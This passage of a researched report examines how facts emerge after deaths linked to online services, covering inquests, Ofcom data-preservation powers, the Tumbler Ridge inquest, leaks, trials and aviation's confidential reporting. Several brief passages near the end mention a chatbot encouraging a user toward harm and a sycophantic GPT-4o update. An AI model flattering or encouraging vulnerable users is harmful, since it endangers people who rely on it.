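At an early hearing, Walker said he would write to the companies behind Instagram, WhatsApp and Snapchat to demand Molly's account data. Adams reported in *Coroner Demands Social Media Firms Hand Over Molly Russell Data* that these were thought to be the first such orders in a British inquest. According to *A family's battle against the tech giants*, Meta's first disclosure of what Molly had saved, liked or shared on Instagram reached her family's lawyers the night before a hearing in late September 2020. That account of the delays comes from Leigh Day, the law firm that represented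 the family, so it gives only one side.

The material was hard to use. Leigh Day's *Pre-inquest reviews into the death of Molly Russell* describes "enormous" spreadsheets with links to private or deactivated profiles, and content the company had redacted. The coroner would have been able to tell from many of those links that Molly had looked at something, but not what it was. A chatbot provider could create a similar problem by handing over a list of dates and flags without the conversations.

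On February 18, 2022, Walker ordered Meta to explain what its algorithms had shown Molly or how they chose material to promote to her. He also asked for research and for posts from private accounts that she had saved or liked. Meta had argued that data protection prevented it from providing this. Within a month it had handed over the equivalent of 36,000 pages, with redactions, according to Leigh Day (2022). Redaction could evidently solve the privacy problem, but Meta used it only after the coroner's order.

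The late disclosure forced Walker to postpone the April hearing until September. According to BBC's *Molly Russell*, the family's lawyers said Meta could and should have produced the material two years earlier, and Meta told the court that this criticism "is not accepted". Leigh Day says Meta still withheld more than 1,200 posts, including some of the most distressing videos later shown in court, until less than a month before the inquest.

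The inquest heard that Molly had saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months (Malay Mail, 2023). Of these, 2,100, or about 13%, related to depression, self-harm or suicide, which is eleven or twelve a day. The count alone does not show how the posts affected her, since a girl who is already depressed may seek them out.

Walker also had evidence of how the posts reached Molly. In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, he found that algorithms had produced "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of which she had not requested. He thought it likely that the material had affected her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". He formally concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content".

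Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, gave evidence in person. *After a 14-year-old Instagram user's suicide, Meta apologizes* (Mellor, 2022) reports that she apologised for some of the content Molly had seen. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, she described content about suicide and self-harm that Molly had seen as "safe" but admitted that some posts could have broken Instagram's rules. The Centre says the inquest was the first time senior executives from Meta and Pinterest had given evidence under oath in a UK court. At an inquest, the family's lawyer can show a company's executive a particular post and ask about it, whereas in the press the company can repeat a general statement about safety for years.

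Walker made no finding in the report on whether anyone at Meta or Pinterest had noticed Molly's account before she died. The companies had the data, but Walker could determine how she died without establishing who had looked at it.

### The companies' replies

Walker sent his report to Meta, Pinterest, Snap, Twitter and the government on October 13, 2022. He raised six concerns:

- Children and adults used the same platforms.
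- The platforms did not verify age at sign-up.
- They did not tailor content to a user's age.
- Algorithms supplied content together with adverts.
- Parents could neither see nor control what their child viewed.
- Parents could not link a child's account to their own to monitor it.

He recommended that the government consider an independent regulator and new legislation, and review several matters, including whether platforms should retain the material a child views. He also suggested that the companies consider regulating themselves.

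All five recipients replied, though Twitter needed an extension until February 2023. Pinterest's reply, *Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell* (2022), was the most specific. It listed five commitments to be completed by the end of 2023, such as showing teenagers less depressive content and paying an outside service to test its moderation. The family or a journalist could then check whether Pinterest had kept them.

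Meta's *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022) mostly describes tools the company already had or was testing, and confirms that it did not provide separate platforms for adults and teenagers. Snap (2022) also lists existing features, and argues that the Apple and Google app stores were the best place for age checks. Twitter's *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2023) argues that teenagers might get useful support from adults on a shared platform. It also points out that Twitter had not been an "interested person", the status that entitles someone to see the evidence and question witnesses, so the company had been unable to examine the basis for the findings it was answering. That is a fair complaint, and a coroner who expects to write to an AI provider would do well to involve the provider from the start.

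Donelan (2022), then the culture secretary, cited the case as a reason to hold platforms to account for harmful content. The Molly Rose Foundation, the charity that Molly's family founded, called the companies' replies "underwhelming and unsurprising" in *MRF Comments On Social Media Responses To Prevention Of Future Deaths Report*. Meta and Snap had nonetheless met their legal duty, which was only to reply.

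### Preserving the data

Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, can help coroners investigate a child's death. Section 101 of the Act has let Ofcom collect information for these investigations since April 1, 2024 (Ofcom, 2024). Ofcom can ask what content the child encountered, how it reached them, what they did with it and what they posted themselves.

That power was of little use if the company had already deleted the data, and a later law added preservation notices. The government had at first planned to limit these to suspected suicides but dropped the condition, so they cover all inquests involving children, according to 5Rights Foundation's *5rights welcomes data bill changes on access to data for child inquests*. Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) gives September 30, 2025 as the date the duty to issue them began. The Chief Coroner's guidance, Courts and Tribunals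 Judiciary's *Obtaining Information Regarding the Use of Online Services*, explains the process:

1. The coroner writes to Ofcom with the child's name and date of birth, any known email addresses and a list of services the child may have used.
2. Ofcom sends each of those services a data preservation notice.
3. The service looks for the child's accounts and takes steps to prevent deletion, or tells Ofcom that it can't find any.
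4. It keeps the data for a year. The coroner can extend this by up to six months at a time, as often as necessary.
5. A coroner who wants to see the data makes a separate request, either to the service or through Ofcom.

The guidance advises coroners to ask for a notice whenever they can't rule out that online activity is relevant, because some services delete data very quickly. If the data turns out to be irrelevant, the coroner can let the notice lapse.

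Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) counts 26 requests for preservation notices in the last three months of 2025 and 93 from January 1 to May 29, 2026. Services complied with all of them. Coroners also made 13 requests for information between April 2024 and May 2026, and every service responded in full or in part.

This perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because a service that truthfully says it can't find an account seems to have done what the notice requires, and an answer "in part" could be very incomplete. Ofcom also appears to count each service separately, so a coroner who named five apps after one death may have added five to the total. Just 13 coroner areas made all 93 of the 2026 requests, and Hertfordshire made 17 of them, so whether anyone preserved a dead child's data may have depended a good deal on where the child lived. Ofcom recorded 44 of the requests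 in March and none in April or May.

Section 247 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, known as Jools' Law, is meant to fix this. A senior coroner in England and Wales will have to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning of the death of a child aged 5 to 17, unless the death needs no investigation or the coroner is satisfied that the child's online activity is irrelevant. Preservation will become the default, although the initial period will be six months instead of a year. By late July 2026 the duty had not begun, and the only part of the section in force was a technical provision about how ministers may write the regulations.

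Parents can also approach a company directly. Ofcom's *Supporting bereaved parents to get the answers they need from online services* (2025) proposed that companies explain how parents can request information, answer promptly and handle complaints properly. These measures only cover how a company handles a request, so it could follow them and still refuse to hand over the conversations.

### The half-hour inquest

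Jools' Law is named after Julian "Jools" Sweeney, who died in April 2022, aged 14. His inquest took place on September 29, 2022, the day before Molly Russell's ended, and lasted less than 30 minutes. The coroner read out all the evidence, which came mainly from the police, and called no witnesses.

On July 16, 2026, the High Court ordered a fresh inquest. *R (Roome) v Senior Coroner for Gloucestershire* (Warby and Williams, 2026) described how little anyone had known about the boy's life online. A police officer without forensic training had looked through his phone by hand. She asked TikTok for his data, but the company would not provide it without a court order, which she couldn't get because she was not investigating a serious enough crime. TikTok told the court that the coroner had never contacted it.

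His mother, Ellen Roome, sold her business and investigated for herself. She found two more TikTok accounts that she believed were his, and obtained data showing about 30 logins a day. TikTok had already deleted some data about his behaviour on the app under its normal retention policy, before it learned that he had died, but it still had his login records and lists of videos he had liked.

The coroner in 2022 had the same Schedule 5 powers that Walker was using in London. A request to TikTok in the first weeks might have saved the behavioural data. But a preservation notice would have helped only with identifiable accounts, and Roome did not tell TikTok about the other two accounts until April 2024. An AI provider could have the same difficulty if a teenager used a second account under a false name. The provider is often the only party with the technical records to link the accounts.

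The judges did not find TikTok at fault, and the company did not oppose a new inquest. Some of the judges' eight reasons for ordering one had nothing to do with social media, such as witnesses the police had not spoken to. They also thought some of the points Roome's lawyer made in writing were close to speculation. They were persuaded by the number of questions nobody had explored, and accepted that the new inquest might reach the same conclusion.

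Doughty Street Chambers argues that after *Roome* a coroner will struggle to justify not seeking such data, because its value is unknown until someone has read it. The barristers also warn that coroners' courts may lack the technology to examine so much material, and that adults can badly misread young people's messages. The risk of misreading is at least as great with chatbot conversations.

### What the British rules leave out

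| Power | In force | What it does | Whose death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 5 notice | Since 2013 | The coroner demands evidence directly | Anyone's |
| Section 163 report | Since January 10, 2024 | Ofcom writes a report for the coroner | Anyone's, but Ofcom had issued none by July 23, 2026 |
| Section 101 request | Since April 1, 2024 | Ofcom obtains information from a service | A child's |
| Data preservation notice | Since September 30, 2025 | A service keeps the child's data | A child's |
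| Jools' Law | Main duty not in force in late July 2026 | The coroner must notify Ofcom | A child's, aged 5 to 17 |

If a man of 30 dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, no preservation notice is available. The coroner can send the provider a Schedule 5 notice, but has to think of doing so before the provider routinely deletes the data.

The newer powers also may not cover every chatbot. The Chief Coroner's guidance refers to services that Ofcom regulates and doesn't mention chatbots. The Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, mainly regulates search services and services where users can see each other's posts. That probably includes a chatbot that searches the web or lets users share characters they have created, but it may not include an app on which a teenager only talks privately to a model. Ofcom can also send preservation notices to "certain others", though it has no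 duty to do so. Its published figures don't name the services involved, so they don't show whether any chatbot provider has received one.

A preservation notice might also fail to cover an adult attacker's conversations. If an 18-year-old in an English town killed several schoolchildren and then herself, the notice would cover information relating to the children who died. The attacker would not be a child, and her conversations might never mention any of them, as OpenAI says was true at Tumbler Ridge. The guidance allows Ofcom to ask about someone else's account where it is relevant to a child's death, but its example is a bully who is still alive. The coroner would probably have to go to the provider directly.

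The examples in section 101 all concern a child's use of a service. A transcript, including the chatbot's replies, would easily fall within them. A reviewer's case note or an email about whether to call the police fits less well, because it records how the company handled what the child wrote. Walker's order for Meta's research suggests that a determined coroner can get internal documents if they are relevant to how the person died. But nobody has to volunteer such a case note, so the coroner has to know that one might exist.

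Foreign law can also limit what Ofcom obtains, according to the guidance. One such law may be the US Stored Communications Act, which OpenAI cited when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations sealed.

### The inquest into the Tumbler Ridge deaths

On March 3, 2026, three weeks after the shooting, British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered an inquest into all nine deaths, including the attacker's. A jury of five to seven people will hear the evidence and can make recommendations, according to the BC Coroners Service's *Chief coroner's statement on Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

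The inquest has a wide scope. CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that it will cover mental health services, how the attacker obtained guns, and access to care in northern and rural communities. It will also examine how online platforms, AI companies and the police share information. That last subject could include OpenAI's decision not to refer the first account, but the jury will have several other subjects to consider. Baidwan said the inquest is "not a fault-finding process".

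He also said that he can't compel OpenAI, an American company, to participate. He expected it to cooperate because most businesses think cooperating is in their interests. That was a reasonable hope in March, because OpenAI had already given the police both accounts. By September the company had refused the province's request for the conversations, and the province was suing it. The coroners service is part of the provincial government, in the Ministry of Public Safety and Solicitor General, so OpenAI's lawyers may worry that whatever they give the coroner will reach a plaintiff.

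The jury could still learn a good deal without OpenAI's help. The plaintiffs' complaints are public and quote the conversations. RCMP officers can testify about what OpenAI sent them and when, which neither side has disclosed. They can also explain what they would have done with a referral in June 2025, which matters because they may have had earlier contact with the family or may have lacked grounds to act. The jury may not learn the reasons for OpenAI's decision, because the people who took part in it are presumably in the United States and will testify only if they agree to.

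Baidwan has not announced a date and said the timing depends on the police investigation and his own. His office usually waits for the police to finish, but he thought that might be less important in this case, and he promised that the inquest would not join the existing backlog. Other cases in the province suggest that the wait could vary widely. A jury sat for nine days in November 2026 to consider the February 2025 death of a 15-year-old boy, according to the BC Coroners Service's *Verdict at Coroner's Inquest* (2026). At that pace, the Tumbler Ridge jury would finish in about November 2027. But the service did not call an inquest into a July 2021 police shooting until November 2026, according to *B.C. coroner calls inquest into RCMP shooting death on Vancouver Island* (Coyne, 2026).

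The verdict on the 15-year-old also illustrates the kind of recommendation a jury can make. The jurors asked health authorities to "consider reviewing" whether staff could find crisis information more easily and lawfully share some of it with emergency responders. A Tumbler Ridge jury could similarly ask OpenAI to consider reviewing its referral threshold. The chief coroner would pass the request on, but OpenAI would be free to decline it.

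## What did social media companies reveal after deaths and attacks?

People outside OpenAI may not learn for years how its staff reached their decision about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Similar disputes about social media began more than a decade ago, and for several of them it is now known how the facts came out. One concerned a murder whose perpetrator had already lost several accounts, and another concerned internal studies that a company had declined to give to senators.

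### The accounts of Lee Rigby's murderer

On May 22, 2013, Michael Adebolajo and Michael Adebowale murdered Fusilier Lee Rigby, a 25-year-old soldier, near his barracks in London. Between them, the men had featured in seven operations by the British intelligence agencies. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, made up of nine parliamentarians who oversee those agencies, spent 18 months investigating what anyone had known and published its findings in *Report on the intelligence relating to the murder of Fusilier Lee Rigby* (2014).

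Its most important discovery was an online conversation from December 2012, five months before the attack. Adebowale told an extremist overseas, whom the committee calls FOXTROT, that he wanted to murder a soldier. He had no definite plan yet, and FOXTROT encouraged him. MI5, the domestic intelligence service, was not actively investigating Adebowale at the time and had never heard of FOXTROT.

Adebowale had eleven accounts with the company that hosted the conversation. Its software had disabled seven of them, five for reasons that included links to terrorism. No employee reviewed the contents of those accounts, and the company told the authorities nothing. Adebowale wrote to FOXTROT from another account, which he closed himself soon afterwards. The software apparently didn't examine what people wrote.

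So the company "knew" that he wanted to kill a soldier only in the weak sense that the words were on its servers. It had flagged other accounts of his for something else. OpenAI had much more information in June 2025, because its staff had read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations before they banned her.

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, learned of the conversation when a third party handed over the material on June 6, 2013, fifteen days after the murder. The committee does not identify the third party. The material included the reasons for each account closure, so it must have originally come from the company's records. GCHQ later got the contents of six accounts from a partner agency, but more than a year after the murder it was still waiting for the other five. The company never explained in detail how its monitoring worked or why it had closed the accounts that seemed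 unrelated to terrorism.

### Would earlier access have saved him?

The committee thought that if MI5 had seen the December conversation, Adebowale would have become a top priority and there was a "significant possibility" that MI5 could have prevented the attack. It found nothing else that could have been decisive. MI5's director general was more cautious, telling the committee that nobody can reliably predict "alternative realities" because staff and resources constantly move between hundreds of investigations.

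The committee also considered what would have happened if the company had reported only the closures. That might have changed MI5's decisions about Adebowale and eventually led it to the conversation. This claim is weaker but more useful for AI providers, since a ban is often the only warning sign they have. The value of such reports would have depended largely on how many other accounts the software was closing for the same reasons, a figure the committee doesn't give. MI5 was already investigating several thousand people linked to Islamist extremism in October 2014, and it might have missed Adebowale's name in a long daily list of automated closures.

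The report makes two different recommendations. Under the first, the company reviews any account it closes over possible links to terrorism, and reports the account if it finds evidence of a specific intention to attack. Under the second, the company notifies the authorities whenever an automatic trigger indicates terrorism, and they decide what to do next. OpenAI followed something like the first procedure before Tumbler Ridge and did not report the account to the police. Under the second, the police would have been told about the account in June, along with a great many harmless ones.

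The committee didn't name the company in its public report, but the BBC's *Facebook hosted Lee Rigby death chat ahead of soldier's murder* (2014) identified it as Facebook. A Facebook spokeswoman would not comment on individual cases but said the company did not allow terrorist content and took steps to keep people from using its service for terrorism. Facebook had told the committee that users could report threatening content and that it prioritized the most serious reports. The committee replied, reasonably, that terrorists are unlikely to report each other.

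Civil liberties groups thought the committee was blaming a platform for the agencies' failures. Isabella Sankey of the campaign group Liberty said the committee "shamefully spins the facts", according to the BBC's *Lee Rigby murder* (2014). The agencies had made mistakes. For example, an application for more intrusive surveillance of Adebowale took nearly twice as long as it should have and reached the Home Office only the day before the murder. The committee doubted, however, that the surveillance would have revealed the plan.

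Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy, argued in *Lee Rigby murder should not be used as excuse* that searching everyone's messages for signs of terrorism would be grossly disproportionate. It also noted that Facebook had supplied data in response to about 72% of British government requests in the first half of 2014, so nobody could assume the company would have ignored a warrant. But the group thought it might be reasonable to identify people whose accounts Facebook had suspended for extremist content, so the two sides were closer on Adebowale's closed accounts than their language suggests.

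The committee's evidence also supports the critics. It read hundreds of classified documents from the agencies, including file notes and emails, and could describe their errors in detail. It knew least about the company, for which it had GCHQ's partial understanding and some correspondence, yet it directed some of its harshest criticism at the company.

The UK's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament Report* (2015) said the company had committed to "rapidly improve the identification of imminent threats" and to report them to law enforcement. It gave no deadline and no way for the public to check whether the company had done so.

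### What Facebook's researchers told their colleagues

On September 14, 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* published *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), an article based on internal research into Instagram, which Facebook owned. The source was Frances Haugen, a former Facebook project manager who had also filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, according to EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021). Facebook renamed itself Meta that October.

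Two studies from late 2019 caused most of the argument. For the one that staff presented in October, researchers held discussions with 40 teenagers in the United States and Britain who were struggling with problems such as poor body image or low mood. They also surveyed about 2,600 teenagers, asking whether they had experienced problems such as feeling lonely, unattractive or suicidal in the past month, and whether any of those feelings had started on Instagram.

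The November study was a survey in six countries, with 22,410 respondents according to Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram harms*. Each person answered six randomly chosen questions about hard experiences in the past 30 days. Anyone who said yes to at least one then answered more questions about a single experience, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse or had no impact. One slide summarized a result as "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

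Facebook's head of research replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021). She objected that the "one in three" figure applied only to girls who had already reported a body image problem. Of those girls, 22% said Instagram had made them feel better and 45.5% said it had made no difference. On the slide's other 11 issues, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. She added that none of this research measured cause and effect.

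The samples could be very small. Facebook said in notes it added to *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* that fewer than 150 teenage girls, across six countries, had answered the questions about body image, so a third of them would be fewer than 50 girls.

The Journal had also reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. Facebook responded in its notes on the October slides that the chart had roughly doubled these figures by leaving out everyone who said none of their problems had started on Instagram. Facebook preferred to say that about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed had suicidal thoughts they felt began on Instagram. That figure is misleading in the other direction, because most of the teenagers surveyed had not reported suicidal thoughts.

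Raychoudhury was right that these studies can't show how much harm Instagram does. Her charge of selective quotation is weaker, because Facebook staff wrote the "one in three" headline and the Journal did mention that the research was about girls "who experience the issues". Her complaint about 40 teenagers doesn't apply to the 2021 surveys of tens of thousands of people that the Journal also described, in which researchers matched the answers with data on what users had seen and for how long.

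Whether Facebook was open about its researchers' findings matters more for disclosure than whether the findings were right. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told Congress that research he had seen suggested social apps could have mental health benefits. According to Wells and colleagues, a presentation to him the previous year had cited the Instagram research. In August 2021 two senators asked for the company's studies on young people. Facebook replied with a six-page letter but did not include the studies, explaining that it kept such research confidential to encourage frank discussion among staff. That is a legitimate concern, but keeping the research confidential is hard to reconcile with Raychoudhury's denial, a month later, that the company had been hiding anything.

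The leaked documents also revealed why, in May 2021, Facebook began offering a feature that hid the number of "likes" on posts. Staff had told Zuckerberg in 2020 that they saw no improvement in users' well-being when they tested it, but executives argued that parents and the press would take it as a sign that Instagram cared. The head of Instagram said publicly at the launch that the change made little difference to how people felt, but he did not mention the executives' argument. Outsiders would have had trouble learning of that argument without a leak.

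Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram and published annotated slides from the two 2019 studies on September 29. It released the slides only after the Journal warned that it was about to publish them, according to Input's *Facebook publishes heavily annotated research on Instagram's toxicity*. The notes help readers interpret the slides, and Facebook could have published both when the senators asked.

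These studies can't show what the company knew before some of the deaths connected with Instagram. Molly Russell, for example, died in 2017, two years before staff presented the studies.

### Two juries in March 2026

Some internal documents have since come out at trial. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as KGM or Kaley sued Meta and YouTube, saying she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers showed the jury documents in which Zuckerberg and other executives described their efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The companies argued that nobody could blame their services for complex mental health problems.

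On March 25 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had failed to warn the plaintiff of the risks. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that it awarded $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Punitive damages in California require proof of malice, oppression or fraud, so what executives said can matter as much as how the apps affected her.

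The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube appealed within days, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). An appeals court could cancel the damages, but people have already seen the documents.

A New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before. The state accused the company of knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to Good Morning America (2026). The concealment claim makes this case more relevant to disclosure. A judge later ordered Meta to put another $567 million into a programme for young people's mental health, as Lopez (2026) reported in *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*. That ruling came only in August, so any appeal of it will be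 less advanced than the ones in California.

The two New Mexico sums total $942 million. Meta made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). At that rate, it would earn $942 million in about six days. A penalty of this size may not persuade a company to publish awkward research, especially if publishing it could invite more lawsuits.

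### The Buffalo investigation

On May 14, 2022, a gunman killed ten Black people and injured three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Governor Kathy Hochul asked the state's attorney general, Letitia James, to investigate the role of online platforms in the attack. James published her findings on October 18, five months after the attack and before the suspect was convicted.

Her office examined how the gunman had used various platforms to plan and publicise the attack. It reviewed thousands of pages of documents and social media content, and obtained internal material and policies from several of the companies, according to Amsterdam News' *AG James and Gov. Hochul release report* (2022). BuzzFeed News reported that the office had used subpoenas, so it didn't have to rely on the companies to volunteer information.

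James concluded that fringe sites such as 4chan had radicalised the gunman. She also blamed "a lack of oversight, transparency, and accountability", as quoted in ASIS's *New York Mass Shooter Followed Footsteps of Previous Attackers Online, Investigation Finds*. She and Hochul called for new laws, including one that would make it a crime for an attacker to create graphic images or videos of a killing.

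This kind of investigation can follow one person across several companies, whereas a leak usually comes from a single company and a plaintiff has to decide whom to sue. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker did move to another company's chatbot, as OpenAI has suggested, an investigator with James's powers could have asked both companies for records in the same month.

### Who brought out the facts, and how quickly

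| Case | What the companies held | Who brought it out | How long the public waited | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Rigby | A conversation about killing a soldier; seven closed accounts | A third party told GCHQ; a parliamentary committee told the public | 18 months after the murder | A promise to report imminent threats |
| Instagram research | Studies of teenage users | An employee's leak | Almost two years after the first slides | A children's app paused; two sets of slides published |
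| Los Angeles trial | Executives' plans to attract and keep children | The plaintiff's lawyers | About nine years after she joined Instagram | $6 million in damages, under appeal |
| Buffalo | Internal content and policies | State investigators with subpoenas | Five months after the attack | Proposals for new laws |

No company in these cases was the first to tell the public. The authorities sometimes learned much sooner than the public did. GCHQ had obtained the conversation with FOXTROT within about two weeks, and OpenAI had contacted the RCMP within eleven days of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Companies seem to find it easier to tell an agency that will keep the information secret. The public then has to wait for somebody else to uncover it, and the evidence may be gone by then, as when TikTok deleted some of Jools Sweeney's data under its ordinary retention policy.

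The Buffalo investigation was the fastest, but the leak and the Los Angeles trial revealed more about what managers were thinking. A committee can learn that software closed seven accounts without learning whether anyone at the company ever discussed reporting such cases to the police.

### How chatbot records differ

When Adebowale wrote about killing a soldier, another person, FOXTROT, read his messages. FOXTROT could have kept a copy or told a friend, or an intelligence agency might have been watching him for its own reasons. On Instagram, other people wrote the posts and many more saw them. A chatbot user is usually talking only to the provider's product, so there may be no other witness.

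The committee's doubts about user reports are much more serious for chatbots. On social media, a frightened follower might report a threat, but almost nobody can report a private conversation with a chatbot except the user or someone who happens to see the screen. If the provider's own detection fails, the danger will probably go unnoticed.

An AI provider would also find it harder to say that it never looked. Facebook's software could close Adebowale's accounts without examining his messages, whereas a chatbot has to process every message to answer it. The danger in a message can still go unnoticed, but the provider can't claim that it had no technical means of checking, as a company that carries encrypted messages may be able to.

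After a death, the provider may have the only complete record. This can help because the whole exchange is in one place, unlike the scattered posts in Molly Russell's case. But if the provider deletes the record or hands over only part of it, there may be no other copy. Adam Raine's parents had his phone, but Suzanne Adams's estate had only the conversations her son had chosen to post.

An AI provider also has more to lose than Facebook did by being open. Facebook could hand over FOXTROT's messages encouraging Adebowale without exposing a fault in its own product. If a chatbot encourages a user, its replies are evidence of a fault in the system, and they are in the same transcript as the warning signs about the user. The provider therefore has a reason to hand over only the user's messages.

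An investigator may want to know whether a chatbot gave a bad reply by rare accident or did so routinely. To find out, she would need to test the same version of the model with the same settings and the same earlier conversation. Instagram's recommendations also change over time, but an AI provider can replace the model that wrote the reply. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update after three days. If someone had died during those three days, the transcript would show what the chatbot wrote, but only OpenAI could let anyone test that version again.

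When a person runs an open-weight model at home, the company that made the model never receives the conversation, so it has nothing to flag or disclose. The only record may be on the user's computer.

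## How does aviation handle warnings that preceded a crash?

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. Six weeks later a Trans World Airlines (TWA) crew made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crash led the United States to create a confidential system for reporting near misses, which has run for 50 years. Aviation handles fatal crashes differently, through public investigations, so an AI company that wants to follow aviation's example has to specify whether it means confidential reporting, public investigation or both.

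### The warning that stayed at United

On December 1, 1974, strong crosswinds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and TWA Flight 514 diverted to Dulles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air crashes, reported in *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) that a controller cleared the crew for their approach while they were still 44 miles from the airport. The captain took this to mean he could descend to 1,800 feet at once. On the way down he noticed that his chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that part of the route, but after discussing it with his crew he decided the clearance overrode the chart.

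The captain in October had believed the same thing about the same clearance. He landed safely, and his crew worked out their mistake on the ground. They reported it to a programme their airline had started that January, which let pilots report mistakes anonymously and promised not to punish them. The NTSB did not name the airline, but NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) identifies it as United.

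In response to the report, United contacted the tower at Dulles, which belonged to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. It also asked several of its own pilots to read the chart, and they all read it correctly. United concluded that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA, and sent its crews a notice reminding them that the words "cleared for approach" "generally put the flightcrew on their own". The TWA captain misunderstood this point. If he had read the notice in November, he might well have stopped his descent when he noticed the 3,400 feet.

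TWA and the FAA both had a general warning before the crash, though the usual account places the warning only at United. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967, and in July 1970 TWA wrote to the FAA that unclear clearances were potentially disastrous. The FAA promised a study, and that December it sent its controllers a notice about the confusion, which it cancelled less than six months later. After the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known pilots might misunderstand the phrase. The NTSB did not accept this, and listed the FAA's failure to act in time as a contributing factor. United's warning was a recent case at the same airport, which would have been much harder to ignore.

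Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said that few cases of this kind reached the FAA because pilots and controllers were afraid of being punished if they reported unsafe conditions. The witnesses wanted a system that gave immunity to anyone who made a report.

A reporting system would help with future misunderstandings, but the FAA also had to fix the one behind this crash. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* lists the more direct changes it made. Controllers began to include altitude limits in this kind of clearance, and airliners had to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground.

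### How the NASA system works

The FAA announced a reporting programme in the spring of 1975, but soon saw that pilots would not admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, the FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but neither licenses nor punishes pilots, to act as an "honest broker". NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System on April 15, 1976, with FAA funding.

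Anyone can send a report. Most reporters are pilots, but flight attendants, controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators use the system too. Suppose a first officer misreads a clearance on a Monday, descends too early and lands safely. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens if she reports it:

1. She fills in a form on paper or online. A strip at the top asks for her name and contact details, and the rest asks what happened.
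2. NASA stamps the form with the date. Two analysts, who have worked in aviation themselves, read it within five working days.
3. If they see a hazard that someone should deal with, they send an alert, without her name, to an organisation that can act on it.
4. An analyst may phone her to clear up details.
5. NASA returns the strip to her and keeps no copy. It removes any other information that could identify her or the people she mentions.
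6. If the analysts chose her report for full analysis, it goes into a public database. NASA destroys the original.

NASA also removes company names from reports, according to a NASA presentation (2021). This gives airlines less reason to discourage staff from reporting. The FAA has agreed not to ask who wrote a report, and its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

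The returned strip can also protect the first officer from a penalty. The FAA might learn about her descent from radar records, and it could still find that she had broken the rules, but it would not fine her or suspend her licence if she met certain conditions. Her mistake must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that she was unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. Finally, she must use the dated strip to prove that she sent her report within ten days of the violation, or of the day when she became aware of it or should have. Because of the deadline, she can't wait months to see whether anyone has noticed.

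Some people report mainly to protect themselves. The FAA acknowledges this on its page about the database, but considers it increasingly unusual. Their motive may not matter much, because a self-interested report about a confusing chart still shows that the chart is confusing.

The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached. The form, a copy of which is reproduced by NASA (2021), has a warning in capital letters not to use it for either. Today's system would not have protected the pilots of Flight 514 if they had survived.

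According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the agency usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. NASA can't order fixes, but an alert is often enough to get a problem fixed. In 2023, for example, NASA issued an alert about two charts that showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a radio beacon, and the FAA arranged to correct them.

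### What the reports cannot measure

NASA has received more than two million reports, but the FAA advises against counting them to judge whether an error is becoming more common. NASA does not investigate most reports, so it doesn't know whether they are accurate, and nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. The number of reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but airlines flew far less during the pandemic, so the drop is weak evidence of how safely they flew.

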